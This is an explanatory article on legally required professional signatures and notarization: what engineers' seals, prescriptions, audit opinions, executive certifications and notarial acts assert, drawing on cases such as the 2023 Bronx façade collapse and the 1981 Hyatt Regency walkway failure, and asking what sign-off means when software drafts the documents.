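# Licensed professional signatures and notarization as required human sign-off

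## What a required signature does

A required signature is one that a legally specified kind of person must provide before a document has legal effect or an office will accept it. Engineers seal building plans, doctors sign prescriptions, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and notaries certify that somebody appeared before them and signed a deed. The signer need not have prepared the document. On certain conditions, the law lets a licensed person sign plans drawn by a junior engineer or a brief drafted by a paralegal. Those conditions matter more now that software can do much of the drafting.

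### A corner pier in the Bronx

In May 2023 the engineer Richard Koenigsberg filed drawings with New York City for repairs to the brick façade of 1915 Billingsley Terrace, a six-storey apartment building in the Bronx. Such drawings need a seal, the mark an engineer uses to show a licence and take responsibility for the work. Section 7209 of the state's Education Law (New York State Senate, *Special provisions*, 2017) requires a professional engineer to seal and sign plans for altering a building before filing them with public officials, whether the engineer or a supervised subordinate drew them. State and local officials may not accept or approve plans without a seal. The law exempts farm buildings, houses of up to 1,500 square feet, and alterations that cost $10,000 or less and do not affect safety.

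Koenigsberg's drawings called for new brick in several places, including a cellar-level pier at one corner of the building. For the method, they referred to a standard detail of a cavity wall, in which the outer layer of brick is a skin and the structure behind it carries the load. But the building's walls and piers were solid masonry, with every layer of brick sharing the weight, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *FEU Inspection Report* (2024). The pier supported the corner of all six floors and the roof. The department's forensic engineers estimated its load at about 232,000 pounds and its safe capacity when intact at about 220,000, which they treated as equal within the accuracy of the estimate. Each brick removed from the cross-section reduced the safe capacity by roughly 8,000 pounds. The drawings did not call for shoring at the pier and only included a general note requiring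 the contractor to brace the work adequately.

On December 11, 2023, workers used a chipping gun on the pier, and it buckled. The masonry above held the corner up for about three and a half minutes before it collapsed from roof to cellar. Nobody died or was seriously injured, but more than 100 people lost their homes. The NYC Department of Buildings blamed the contractor for removing the pier without shoring and the engineer for failing to identify it as load-bearing (*City Releases Investigation Report Into 2023 Bronx Building Collapse*, 2024).

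Four days after the collapse, the city suspended Koenigsberg's authority to inspect façades and sought to revoke it permanently (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023). He and the city settled in February without a disciplinary hearing. He accepted a two-year suspension from façade inspections in the city, paid a $10,000 fine and agreed to wind down his business over four months, according to *Mayor Adams Announces Two-Year Suspension for Professional Engineer* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2024). The city also audited all 368 façade reports he had filed in 2023. It referred the separate matter of his state licence to the state's disciplinary office, which was still reviewing the case in November 2024. Tenants sued his firm, the landlord, the contractor and two city agencies for at least $10 million, CBS News reported in *Tenants who lost homes in 2023 Bronx partial building collapse*.

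### Four functions

A seal has at least four functions, and the Bronx case shows that they are distinct.

One purpose of a required signature is to identify a person. A New York engineer's seal shows a name and a licence number, so an official can look the engineer up. The City of Elk Grove's *Buildings Exempt from Licensed Architect or Registered Engineer Requirements* notes that a California agency issuing building permits has to determine that whoever signed the plans holds the appropriate licence. A licence is the state's permission to practise a profession, normally earned through education, supervised experience and examinations. A public body called a licensing board grants the licence and can revoke it. In New York the Board of Regents does this for more than 50 professions, and practising one of them without a licence is a felony, according to the New York State Education Department.

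The signer also states that certain work was done. Under the New York State Education Department's guideline *Professional Seals and Signatures*, an engineer who seals a document indicates that, to the best of their knowledge and ability, the work is accurate, meets the applicable codes and follows "normal and customary standards of practice". An engineer who seals somebody else's work must first write a thorough evaluation of it, covering the drawings, the calculations and the codes used to check them, and keep that evaluation for six years. Many states call the required involvement "responsible charge", meaning direct control and personal supervision of the work. The Texas Attorney General's *RQ-0426-GA* describes the seal as assurance that an engineer prepared the plan and "endeavored" to make it conform to the legal requirements. This is a weaker assurance than a layperson may expect,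 because it covers who did the work and the effort they made but does not guarantee that the building will stand.

This is the part that failed in the Bronx, where the forensic engineers concluded that Koenigsberg had not analysed the pier enough to know whether it could carry its load during the repair. The original 1926 drawings showed the pier and the beams resting on it, and he could have requested them from the department's records room. His own drawings mentioned no doubts about the pier and did not call for anyone to open up the brickwork to check it.

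A signature can also affect liability. According to the guideline, an engineer who seals another's documents may be seen as accepting responsibility for them "as though the licensee had personally prepared all documents". That responsibility takes two forms, which work differently.

Discipline is punishment by the profession's regulator, and it protects future clients more than it helps past ones. New York's penalties range from a reprimand to loss of the licence, and include suspension and fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The penalties imposed are often among the more lenient ones. In one 2025 case listed by the New York State Education Department, a professional engineer agreed to a $7,500 fine, five years' probation and a five-year suspension, which the state stayed so that he could keep working.

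The other kind is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, for which the injured person can sue. Professionals are judged against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the same position. An engineer who met that standard was not negligent, even if the work was wrong. Negligence also doesn't always lead to discipline, because New York's definition of misconduct covers gross negligence on a single occasion but ordinary negligence only when it happens more than once. Professional liability insurance pays for the defence and the damages when a client or bystander sues for negligence, though policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. There is therefore usually money to pay a claim, and an insurer with an interest in how the signer works.

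The remaining function of a required signature is to act as a gate, so that the next step cannot happen until somebody signs. New York's ban on accepting unsealed plans is a gate. So is the Texas rule, in extracts published by the City of Alamo Heights, that an official may accept a plan only if an engineer prepared it, with the seal as evidence. Often no city engineer reads the plans after they are sealed. Since 1995 New York City has run a programme called professional certification, in which an engineer or architect certifies that the plans comply with the law and the city accepts them with less than full examination. If all the documents are present, the NYC Department of Buildings approves the application at the end of data entry, according to its page *Professional Certification*. Koenigsberg filed his application through this programme on May 18. The department approved it on June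 3, and the contractor had a permit on June 13.

The NYC Department of Buildings mostly checks certified filings after accepting them. Under its *Buildings Bulletin 2025-005* (2025), acceptance on certification has the same force as approval after a full examination, and the department relies on the truth of what the engineer has certified. New buildings and enlargements get a zoning audit first. Otherwise, the department audits a representative sample after issuing permits, and may audit others after a complaint or on evidence of a violation. In July 2025 it stopped accepting underpinning and excavation supports on certification, but façade repairs are not on the list of exclusions. The city must permanently revoke the certification privileges of anyone who makes a false or non-compliant certification while on probation, according to the department's *LL 108/2019 Notification Regarding Sanctions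 for False or Non-Compliant Professionally-Certified Filings*.

At Billingsley Terrace, the city knew whose drawings they were, the project cleared the sign-off requirement on schedule, and afterwards there was someone to suspend and someone to sue. Only the statement about the work was wrong, and the other functions would not have revealed the error in time. The same pattern occurs when an engineer seals plans without reading them. When a forger uses a stolen seal, the plans also clear the requirement, but the name on them belongs to someone who never saw them.

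Signers can also openly disclaim part of what a signature normally does. Clients sometimes ask an engineer to seal "as-built" drawings, which record a building as the contractor finished it, even though the engineer did not observe the construction. New York's guideline allows this if the engineer adds a note that the drawings compile information from others and gives its source. The seal still identifies the engineer, but the engineer is vouching for much less, and a reader who skips the note will miss that.

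### Six required signatures compared

The same four functions appear in other professions in very different proportions. The table gives the usual American rules, using New York's rules for engineers, federal controlled-drug rules for prescriptions, public-company rules for auditors and officers, and federal court rules for filings. State law governs notaries, and the details vary.

| Document | Who may sign | What the signer must have done | Who refuses it unsigned | Penalty for false signing |
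|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering plans | A licensed professional engineer | Prepared the plans, supervised the subordinate who did, or evaluated another's work in writing | The buildings department or other public official | Fines, suspension or loss of licence; loss of certification privileges |
| Prescriptions | A practitioner licensed by the state and registered to prescribe controlled drugs | Prescribed for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice | The pharmacist | Suspension or loss of licence; prosecution under the drug laws |
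| Audit opinions | An independent accounting firm registered with the federal audit regulator | Audited the accounts under that regulator's standards | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Fines, a ban on auditing public companies, loss of licence; prosecution for fraud |
| Officers' certifications | The chief executive and the chief financial officer | Reviewed the company's report and evaluated the controls behind it | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Fines; up to 20 years in prison if wilful |
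| Court filings | A lawyer for the party, or the party if it has no lawyer | Made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law | The court, which strikes the paper unless the signer promptly corrects the omission | Court sanctions; professional discipline for lawyers |
| Notarial acts | A notary with a state commission | Identified the person who appeared and witnessed the signature, acknowledgment or oath | The land records office, for a deed | Loss of commission, damages and, in many states, criminal charges |

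The last column includes penalties for both dishonesty and bad work. The officer faces prison only for certifying a report while knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements, whereas the engineer can also lose their licence for honest but very bad work. A penalty that applies only to knowing violations deters lying but does little to prevent carelessness.

The gatekeepers also differ in whether they share responsibility for what was signed. The U.S. Code's *Prescriptions* bars pharmacists from dispensing Schedule II drugs, the most tightly controlled medicines in ordinary use, without a practitioner's written prescription, outside narrow exceptions such as emergencies. Under the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a federal drug regulation, the prescriber has the main responsibility for proper prescribing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist" who fills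 the order, and the pharmacist can also lose a licence. New York City's data-entry stage for certified façade repairs has no equivalent second professional, and neither does a land records office. A clerk there looks for the notary's certificate and generally does not ask whether the deed is fair or its contents true.

Notarial acts cause the most misunderstanding. A notary vouches for the person signing, not for the document's content. If a woman swears before a notary that she owns a house, the notary's certificate is evidence that she appeared and swore, not that she owns the house. Notarization doesn't correct errors in a contract, and a notary may meet every legal requirement without reading it. Of the four functions, a notarial act serves almost entirely as identification and gate. It also includes a statement of work done, but that work is checking a person and watching an act, and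 the notary's liability is limited to roughly that work.

Requiring a human signature therefore establishes little, on its own, about how much the signer checked. The signer could be an engineer who spent three weeks on the calculations or a notary who spent three minutes checking a driving licence.

The older rules were written without software in mind, so it is unclear which of the four functions remain when software prepares the document. *Practice Standards*, in the Utah Code, lists the plans an engineer may seal by who prepared them: the engineer, an employee or drafter under supervision, another licensed professional, or somebody exempt from licensing. The engineer must thoroughly review the work of other licensed professionals and exempt persons, and make any necessary corrections, before submitting the final version. Every preparer on the list is a person. A plan generated by software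 presumably counts as the engineer's own, as a plan made with a calculator does. If so, the explicit duty of thorough review does not obviously apply, because it was written for other people's work. The seal would still carry a name, the permit office would still take the plan, and an injured tenant would still have someone to sue, but it is much less clear what the engineer would be stating about the work.

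## Engineers' seals and doctors' prescriptions, 1907 to 2019

Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers in 1907. When Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, people who wanted water for irrigation had to file maps of the streams, canals and reservoirs they meant to use. Many of the mapmakers had no training, and their mistakes made it hard for Johnston's staff to supervise the state's water, according to *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers. Johnston and several colleagues wrote the bill, which required anyone who presented themselves to the public as an engineer or land surveyor to register with the state.

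Charles Bellamy received the first licence that August. Johnston later reported a change "in the character of maps and plans" that applicants filed, according to ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, although that account says they were seeking mining permits, not water permits. Johnston's own report is the only evidence that the law worked, but it does address the relevant outcome, the quality of documents filed with a public office.

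Most states took decades to follow. Fewer than 30 had a licensing law in the early 1930s. Another 17 adopted one between 1935 and 1940, and Montana was the last to do so, in 1947, according to NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure*.

In March 1937 a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, killing nearly 300 students and teachers. The public blamed a faulty gas connection and, at least in part, poor engineering, according to *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archival record from SNAC. Legislators responded by passing an engineer registration act as an emergency measure, and the governor signed it on May 28, according to *The Texas Engineering License* (2013), from Lessons of the 1937 Texas School Explosion. The stated concern was that the public could not tell who was qualified to practise engineering.

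Texas did not require an examination for an engineering licence until 1992. Before then, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors judged applicants on their education and experience. As a result, some Texas engineers found it difficult or impossible to get a licence in another state.

Disasters explain only part of the spread of engineering licensing laws. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) lobbied for them from its founding in the 1930s. Its founder, the bridge builder David Steinman, promoted licensing as the best way for engineers to raise their public standing. Licensing served both the profession and the public, and the timing of the laws doesn't show which mattered more to legislators.

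### What an engineer must do before sealing

In the early years no state board accepted another state's licence. In 1920 the Iowa board invited the other boards to form a council, which became the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). Its members are the state licensing boards, and it publishes model laws and rules that have no force until a state adopts them. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge only in the usual way, as direct control and personal supervision.

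That phrase could cover a good deal or very little. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) make it more definite. An engineer has responsible charge of a document only after meeting, and documenting, four conditions:

1. The client made the request directly to the engineer or to someone at the engineer's firm.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the document and contributed to it before it was complete.
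3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes to the final version, and made them.

An engineer who first sees a set of drawings when they are finished fails the second condition, no matter how carefully they read them. An engineer may take over from somebody who has become unavailable, or adapt a standard design to a new site, but must redo all the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes, and can keep only work such as drafting.

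Until 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could have responsible charge only over their own employees. The state board then extended it to subcontractors and other outsiders (Tripp, 2024, *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*). As a condition, the engineer must have the power to change or reject the work while it is in progress, know its scope and limitations, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they understand them. If the board asks, the engineer must prove all this from records. Tripp, the board's lawyer, reprints an older list of ten questions for engineers to ask themselves, including whether they spent enough time during the work to understand the details and whether they knew the capabilities and methods of the people doing it.

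The board opens few cases on its own. It regulates more than 41,000 licensees, counting firms, and had 164 cases in its 2025 fiscal year, according to *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation that also applies responsible charge to work done with AI. Members of the public brought 40% of the cases, the board itself 12%, and building inspection departments 3%. An engineer who seals work without supervising it is therefore unlikely to face a case unless somebody complains.

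States also differ on how much involvement they require. New York and Utah accept a thorough review for some work done by other people, but that review alone would not satisfy the model rules.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, while between 1,500 and 2,000 people were there. The collapse killed 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year.

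The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof through both walkways, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). Where a rod passed through a walkway, a hollow steel beam rested on a nut and washer fixed to the rod. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had difficulty making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods instead, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and the other from those beams to the second floor.

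The change from one rod to two doubles the load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam, even though the walkways weigh the same and still hang from the same roof. Suppose each walkway puts a load *P* on each of its connections. With a single rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway, so it carries *P*. The nut under the second-floor beam also carries *P*, and only the upper part of the rod carries 2*P*. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam holds up both walkways and carries 2*P*.

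Even before the change, the connection had only about 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required. The change reduced that to 31%. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell, a load far below what the code required them to bear. It concluded that the original design, though it violated the code, would have held that night.

Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E., had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, an engineer at the firm, was in direct charge of the design. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. However, his drawings showed them as though the engineer had already designed them, and omitted load information that had appeared in his sketches, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers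 & Land Surveyors* (1988). Havens assumed from the drawings that the connections had been designed, and nobody calculated whether the connection was strong enough.

Somebody should have noticed the problem during the review of the shop drawings, the detailed drawings that a fabricator makes from the engineer's drawings and sends back for approval before cutting any steel. A technician at G.C.E. asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the switch from one to two, and Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not do the calculations needed to check the new arrangement or work out what the finished connection would look like. Even so, the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed. The city had also reviewed the walkway design, but the review notes that investigators obtained were about protecting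 the steel from fire.

The engineers then got another chance to check the walkways after the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Among other things, it found that Gillum had sealed a key drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988, more than six years after the collapse.

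The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, and Havens did have engineers capable of it. Gillum added that he could not be responsible for what Havens's employees drew because he had no authority over them, a reasonable argument if responsibility follows control. But under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any plan for a project is responsible for all of the project's engineering unless they attach a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. The court held that custom could not override the statute and that the duty was "non-delegable", meaning that an engineer can give the work to somebody else but remains responsible for it. The discipline did not depend on the deaths, because the engineers had breached their duty, at the latest, once the defective design went into the building with their approval.

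Engineers could still delegate parts of a design after the ruling. Under a rule published by the Missouri Secretary of State, the engineer of record, who has overall responsibility, can delegate a portion to a specialist by setting out the requirements in writing. The specialist seals that portion, and the engineer of record must review it. This addresses what went wrong between Duncan and Havens, because the paperwork must now show who is designing what.

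### Engineering that needs no seal

The court also held Gillum responsible because, if the engineer of record could rely on a steel fabricator's staff, there might be no licensed person answerable for the connection. Missouri does not require a licence for a manufacturer's full-time employees when their engineering relates to its own products, and the judges thought that this exemption probably covered the fabricator's staff.

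This exemption, usually called the industrial exemption, leaves much engineering outside the licensing system. Someone who designs a washing machine for its manufacturer generally needs neither a licence nor a seal. Texas's 1937 act had no such broad exemption. The state exempted employees of private industry in 1965, at the request of companies that considered the licence requirement unnecessarily restrictive. The model law still has no exemption for manufacturers, and its definition of engineering expressly covers products and machines, but many states have not followed it on this point.

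About 28% of the 1.8 million engineers in the United States hold a licence, according to the NSPE. Some of the rest are covered by the exemption, and others work under a licensed engineer who takes responsibility for their work.

Defenders of the exemption usually argue that other safeguards take the place of a seal. A manufacturer can test prototypes before selling a product, while the builder of a single hotel cannot. Product liability law also lets injured customers sue the company, often without proving that anybody was careless. The objection is that both safeguards apply to the company. No individual engineer has a signature to withhold when a manager wants to ship an unsafe design, or a licence to lose for giving in. There is also usually no official who can refuse unsealed drawings of a washing machine, as a permit office can for a building.

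Software never acquired a seal either, although some engineers tried to give it one. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. Other bodies developed a licensing exam anyway, including the NSPE, the Texas board, IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society, according to the NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Candidates first sat the exam in 2013.

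The software exam had only 81 candidates over its first five sittings, and only 19 people registered for April 2018, according to NCEES. One set of NCEES results lists 16 people taking the software exam for the first time, against 1,608 for the electrical power exam. Across all professional engineering exams, there were 26,369 test takers in 2021–22, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2022). NCEES policy requires a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates across two consecutive sittings. The board of directors voted in February 2018 to end the software exam, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

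IEEE-USA InSight puts part of the blame on the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, since many good programmers had the wrong background for it. But removing that obstacle probably wouldn't have created much demand, because most programmers work for companies that don't need licensed staff, and no public office refuses software for lacking a seal. Someone who passed the licensing exam gained a title but could do very little work that an unlicensed colleague couldn't.

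### How medicines came to need a prescription

Medicines went from open sale to requiring a prescription, and the turning point was also a disaster in 1937. That autumn, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, which its chemist had dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The product killed more than 100 people, and no law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

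Until then Americans could buy most medicines without seeing a doctor, with narcotics as the main exception. The 1938 Act did not directly change this. It required drug labels to carry adequate directions for use but let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) make exceptions. The FDA excused drugs whose labels restricted them to prescription sale, since the doctor would supply the directions. In practice this left much of the choice to manufacturers, so one company could sell a drug over the counter while another sold it only on prescription.

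The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 put the distinction into the statute. Its sponsors, Representative Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, had both been pharmacists. The amendment covers drugs that are unsafe to use "except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The reason may be a drug's toxicity or how patients have to take it. Pharmacists need a practitioner's prescription to dispense these drugs and the practitioner's authorization to refill them. The prescription could be written or oral, so for most of these drugs a practitioner could give the order by telephone, as long as the pharmacist promptly wrote it down and filed it.

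The amendment did not specify what the practitioner had to do before giving the order, and it has no equivalent of responsible charge. For most drugs, state medical rules and the standard of care determine what is required. Congress was stricter about controlled drugs such as opioids. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after a teenager who died after buying painkillers online, generally requires a practitioner to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet, with exceptions for telemedicine.

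Pharmacists have a separate responsibility for controlled drugs, but they don't have to repeat the diagnosis. In *United States v. Hayes* (1979), a federal appeals court explained that pharmacists must not fill an order when they know that the prescriber issued it outside the scope of medical practice. The check on ordinary drugs is more routine. A 1990 federal law required states to have pharmacists screen Medicaid patients' prescriptions before filling them, looking for problems such as wrong doses, allergies and dangerous combinations. These checks catch errors visible from the prescription and the patient's records, but a pharmacist would find it much harder to spot a plausible prescription for a condition the patient doesn't have.

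### Who counts as a prescriber

The 1951 amendment refers to a "practitioner licensed by law" rather than a doctor. States license practitioners through medical boards and their counterparts in other professions, and each state decides which professions may prescribe which drugs. Anyone prescribing controlled drugs also needs a federal registration, which requires the state's permission first. A state can therefore let more professions prescribe without Congress amending the 1951 rule.

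Nurses were the largest group to benefit. In the 1970s states began to let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced clinical training, prescribe drugs. Many states required a written agreement with a doctor, and some excluded controlled drugs. By 2006, when Georgia changed its law, nurse practitioners could prescribe in every state. Florida was the last to let them prescribe controlled drugs, in a 2016 law. Medical associations often opposed these changes, arguing that nurses had much less training in diagnosis, while supporters pointed to places with too few doctors. The agreements with doctors were a compromise, and the amount of supervision they involved varied widely. By 2019 more than 20 states had dropped the agreements for experienced nurse practitioners.

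Pharmacists gained narrower powers. Washington State let them manage patients' drugs under agreements with doctors from 1979, and Oregon began allowing them to prescribe hormonal contraceptives in 2016. A 2017 Idaho law went further, allowing pharmacists to prescribe without a doctor's agreement in limited circumstances, such as when a condition is minor and usually clears up on its own or when no new diagnosis is needed. Letting pharmacists prescribe weakens their check on the prescriber, because the same person may both write the order and fill it. A licensed person is still responsible for the decision, a requirement that Utah's later trials of AI prescribing put in question.

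## Audit opinions and certified filings since 1933

In 1933 Congress made an accountant's signature a condition of selling new securities to the public. The Securities Act, passed after the stock market crash of 1929, required companies to first file a registration statement containing a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement that an independent accountant had certified. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules extended the requirement to public companies' annual reports.

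During the 1933 hearings, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. For decades afterwards, the profession mostly checked itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed this by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. Its inspectors found that firms had signed without enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits examined in 2023 and 39% of those examined in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they are riskier, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

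### What the auditor asserts and who signs

An audit opinion is an auditor's conclusion about accounts that the company's managers prepared. In a clean, or unqualified, opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results under the applicable accounting rules. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, and examines only a sample of the evidence behind the figures. The PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the current standard, also requires the report to describe this work and state that the firm is registered with the PCAOB and required to be independent of the company.

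PCAOB's *AS 3105* calls for a qualified opinion when the accounts break the accounting rules in a material way or the auditor can't get enough evidence, unless the problem is serious enough for an adverse opinion or a refusal to give an opinion. The SEC generally treats accounts with any of these outcomes as deficient, so in practice a public company needs a clean opinion. This gives the auditor leverage, because managers who want to file must either correct the accounts or persuade the auditor that no correction is needed. Companies also depend on the signer remaining in good standing. Clients of the audit firm BF Borgers had to find new auditors when the SEC barred it in 2024.

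In the United States, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, signs the firm's name on the report. An earlier PCAOB standard accepted either a manual or a printed signature. An investor who reads the report learns which firm did the audit but not who led it.

Britain used to do the same. In 2005 *Shareholder involvement*, a proposal from ICAEW, the main accountants' body in England and Wales, recommended naming the partners who signed, in response to shareholders' concerns. The Companies Act 2006 then required the partner in charge to sign in their own name on behalf of the firm, for financial years beginning in April 2008 or later. Under the Act, this role does not add to the partner's civil liability. The European Union also adopted a personal signature rule in 2006, according to *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024), and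 countries such as Germany and Australia had already named partners in audit reports for decades.

### Liability under Section 11

Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, also lets buyers of a security sue if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The possible defendants include everyone who signed the statement and every director. The signers must include the company's chief executive, its chief financial and accounting officers and a majority of its board, according to McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933*.

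Accountants are liable for the parts they certified, if they consented to being named. Section 11 applies the same rule to engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement". An engineer who lets a mining company quote their report on its reserves in a registration statement is liable on the same terms as an auditor.

Section 11 is much harsher on the signer than an ordinary negligence claim. To avoid liability, the auditor has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe that the figures were true. The company doesn't have this defence. The investor doesn't have to prove that the auditor was careless, and usually doesn't even need to have read the accounts. If an investor pays $20 for a share in a public offering and sues when it is worth $12, the claim is for $8, less any part of the fall that the defendants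 can prove had another cause.

An early decision, *Shonts v. Hirliman* (1939), read the auditor's duty narrowly. A company signed a lease after its auditors had certified the books, and did not disclose it. According to *Securities Legislation* (1940), a note in the Michigan Law Review, the court held that the auditors were not liable because they couldn't have discovered a lease that did not yet exist. But under Section 11, the test is whether the registration statement was true when it took effect, which can be months after the audit.

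*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) was much worse for auditors. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public shortly before it went bankrupt. Its auditors, Peat Marwick, had sent a senior accountant to check whether anything important had changed since the audited balance sheet. He was not yet a certified public accountant and had never worked as a senior before. He spent 20½ hours on the review and did little to verify the answers he was given. The judge held him only to the profession's own standards but found that he had not met them, so the firm had not proved its defence.

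An auditor's signature also protects the other signers. Directors need only show that they had no reasonable ground to think the audited figures untrue, and they don't have to investigate for themselves. But in the litigation over WorldCom, a telecoms company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, a judge ruled in 2004 that the banks selling its bonds could not rely on audited accounts if they had ignored warning signs.

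Auditors can also face claims over what they say about their own work. Investors in the insurer AmTrust sued its auditor, BDO, for fraud under the 1934 Act, alleging that BDO had signed its opinion before finishing the audit. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that BDO's standard statement that it had followed auditing standards was too general to matter to investors. The SEC disagreed, and in 2024 the court reversed itself and let the claim proceed, reasoning that investors would have little reason to trust the figures in a report without that statement.

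### What executives certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act added two more required signatures in 2002. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the companies' chief executives said they had not known about the false accounting. Congress responded by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports.

Under Section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They must state that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.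 SEC rules fix the wording and bar officers from having someone else sign under a power of attorney.

Section 906, which carries the criminal penalties, requires the officers to certify that the report complies with the 1934 Act and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

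The chief executive of a large company cannot check the accounts personally, so many companies ask divisional managers and finance staff to sign internal certificates before the chief executive signs. This may lead managers and staff to check their own figures more carefully. The certificates also give the chief executive evidence of having relied on others in good faith.

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive to stand trial under Section 906. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Four years later, an Alabama judge found him responsible for the fraud in a shareholders' suit, where the standard of proof is lower, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

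Investors who sue for fraud must show that an officer knew a statement was false or was extremely reckless, and a signed certification does not prove this. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a false certification supports such a claim only if the officer had reason to know of the problem, for example because of glaring irregularities in the accounts. Otherwise, every accounting error would be evidence that whoever signed had committed fraud. Several other appeals courts have agreed.

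The SEC has more room to act against officers. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), another appeals court ruled that the agency can sue officers for certifying false reports, as well as for failing to certify. It also held that officers may have to repay bonuses and profits from share sales when misconduct at the company leads it to correct its accounts, even if the misconduct was somebody else's. Repayment is the one consequence here that honest reliance on subordinates does not prevent. An executive who trusts a competent finance department and sees no warning signs is usually safe from both prison and investors' fraud claims, whereas the Missouri engineer Jack Gillum lost his licence over a connection he had left to others.

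### Does a personal signature change an auditor's work?

In 2009 the PCAOB asked whether American audit partners should sign reports in their own names. It suggested that "the act of signing itself" might make partners feel more accountable, as it hoped the officers' certifications had done. Audit firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect and regulators to satisfy. They also worried that a partner named in a report included in a registration statement might become personally liable under Section 11.

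As a compromise, firms have had to name the engagement partner on a separate document, Form AP, since January 2017, normally within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The form goes into a public database and is not part of the registration statement. According to the PCAOB's explanation, which the SEC published in 2016, naming partners there should therefore not create Section 11 liability. Investor groups had generally preferred a signature, or at least a name in the report itself.

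The most encouraging evidence came from Britain. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after partners began signing, and also with companies in the United States and other European countries. After the change, auditors issued more qualified reports and charged higher fees, and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target.

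Abnormal accruals also fell. Accruals are amounts a company records before the cash moves, such as a sale on credit. Researchers call the part a statistical model can't explain "abnormal" and treat it as a sign of possible manipulation. Relative to the comparison companies, the British figure fell by 0.041, or about 4% of a company's assets, in a sample of 2,104 observations.

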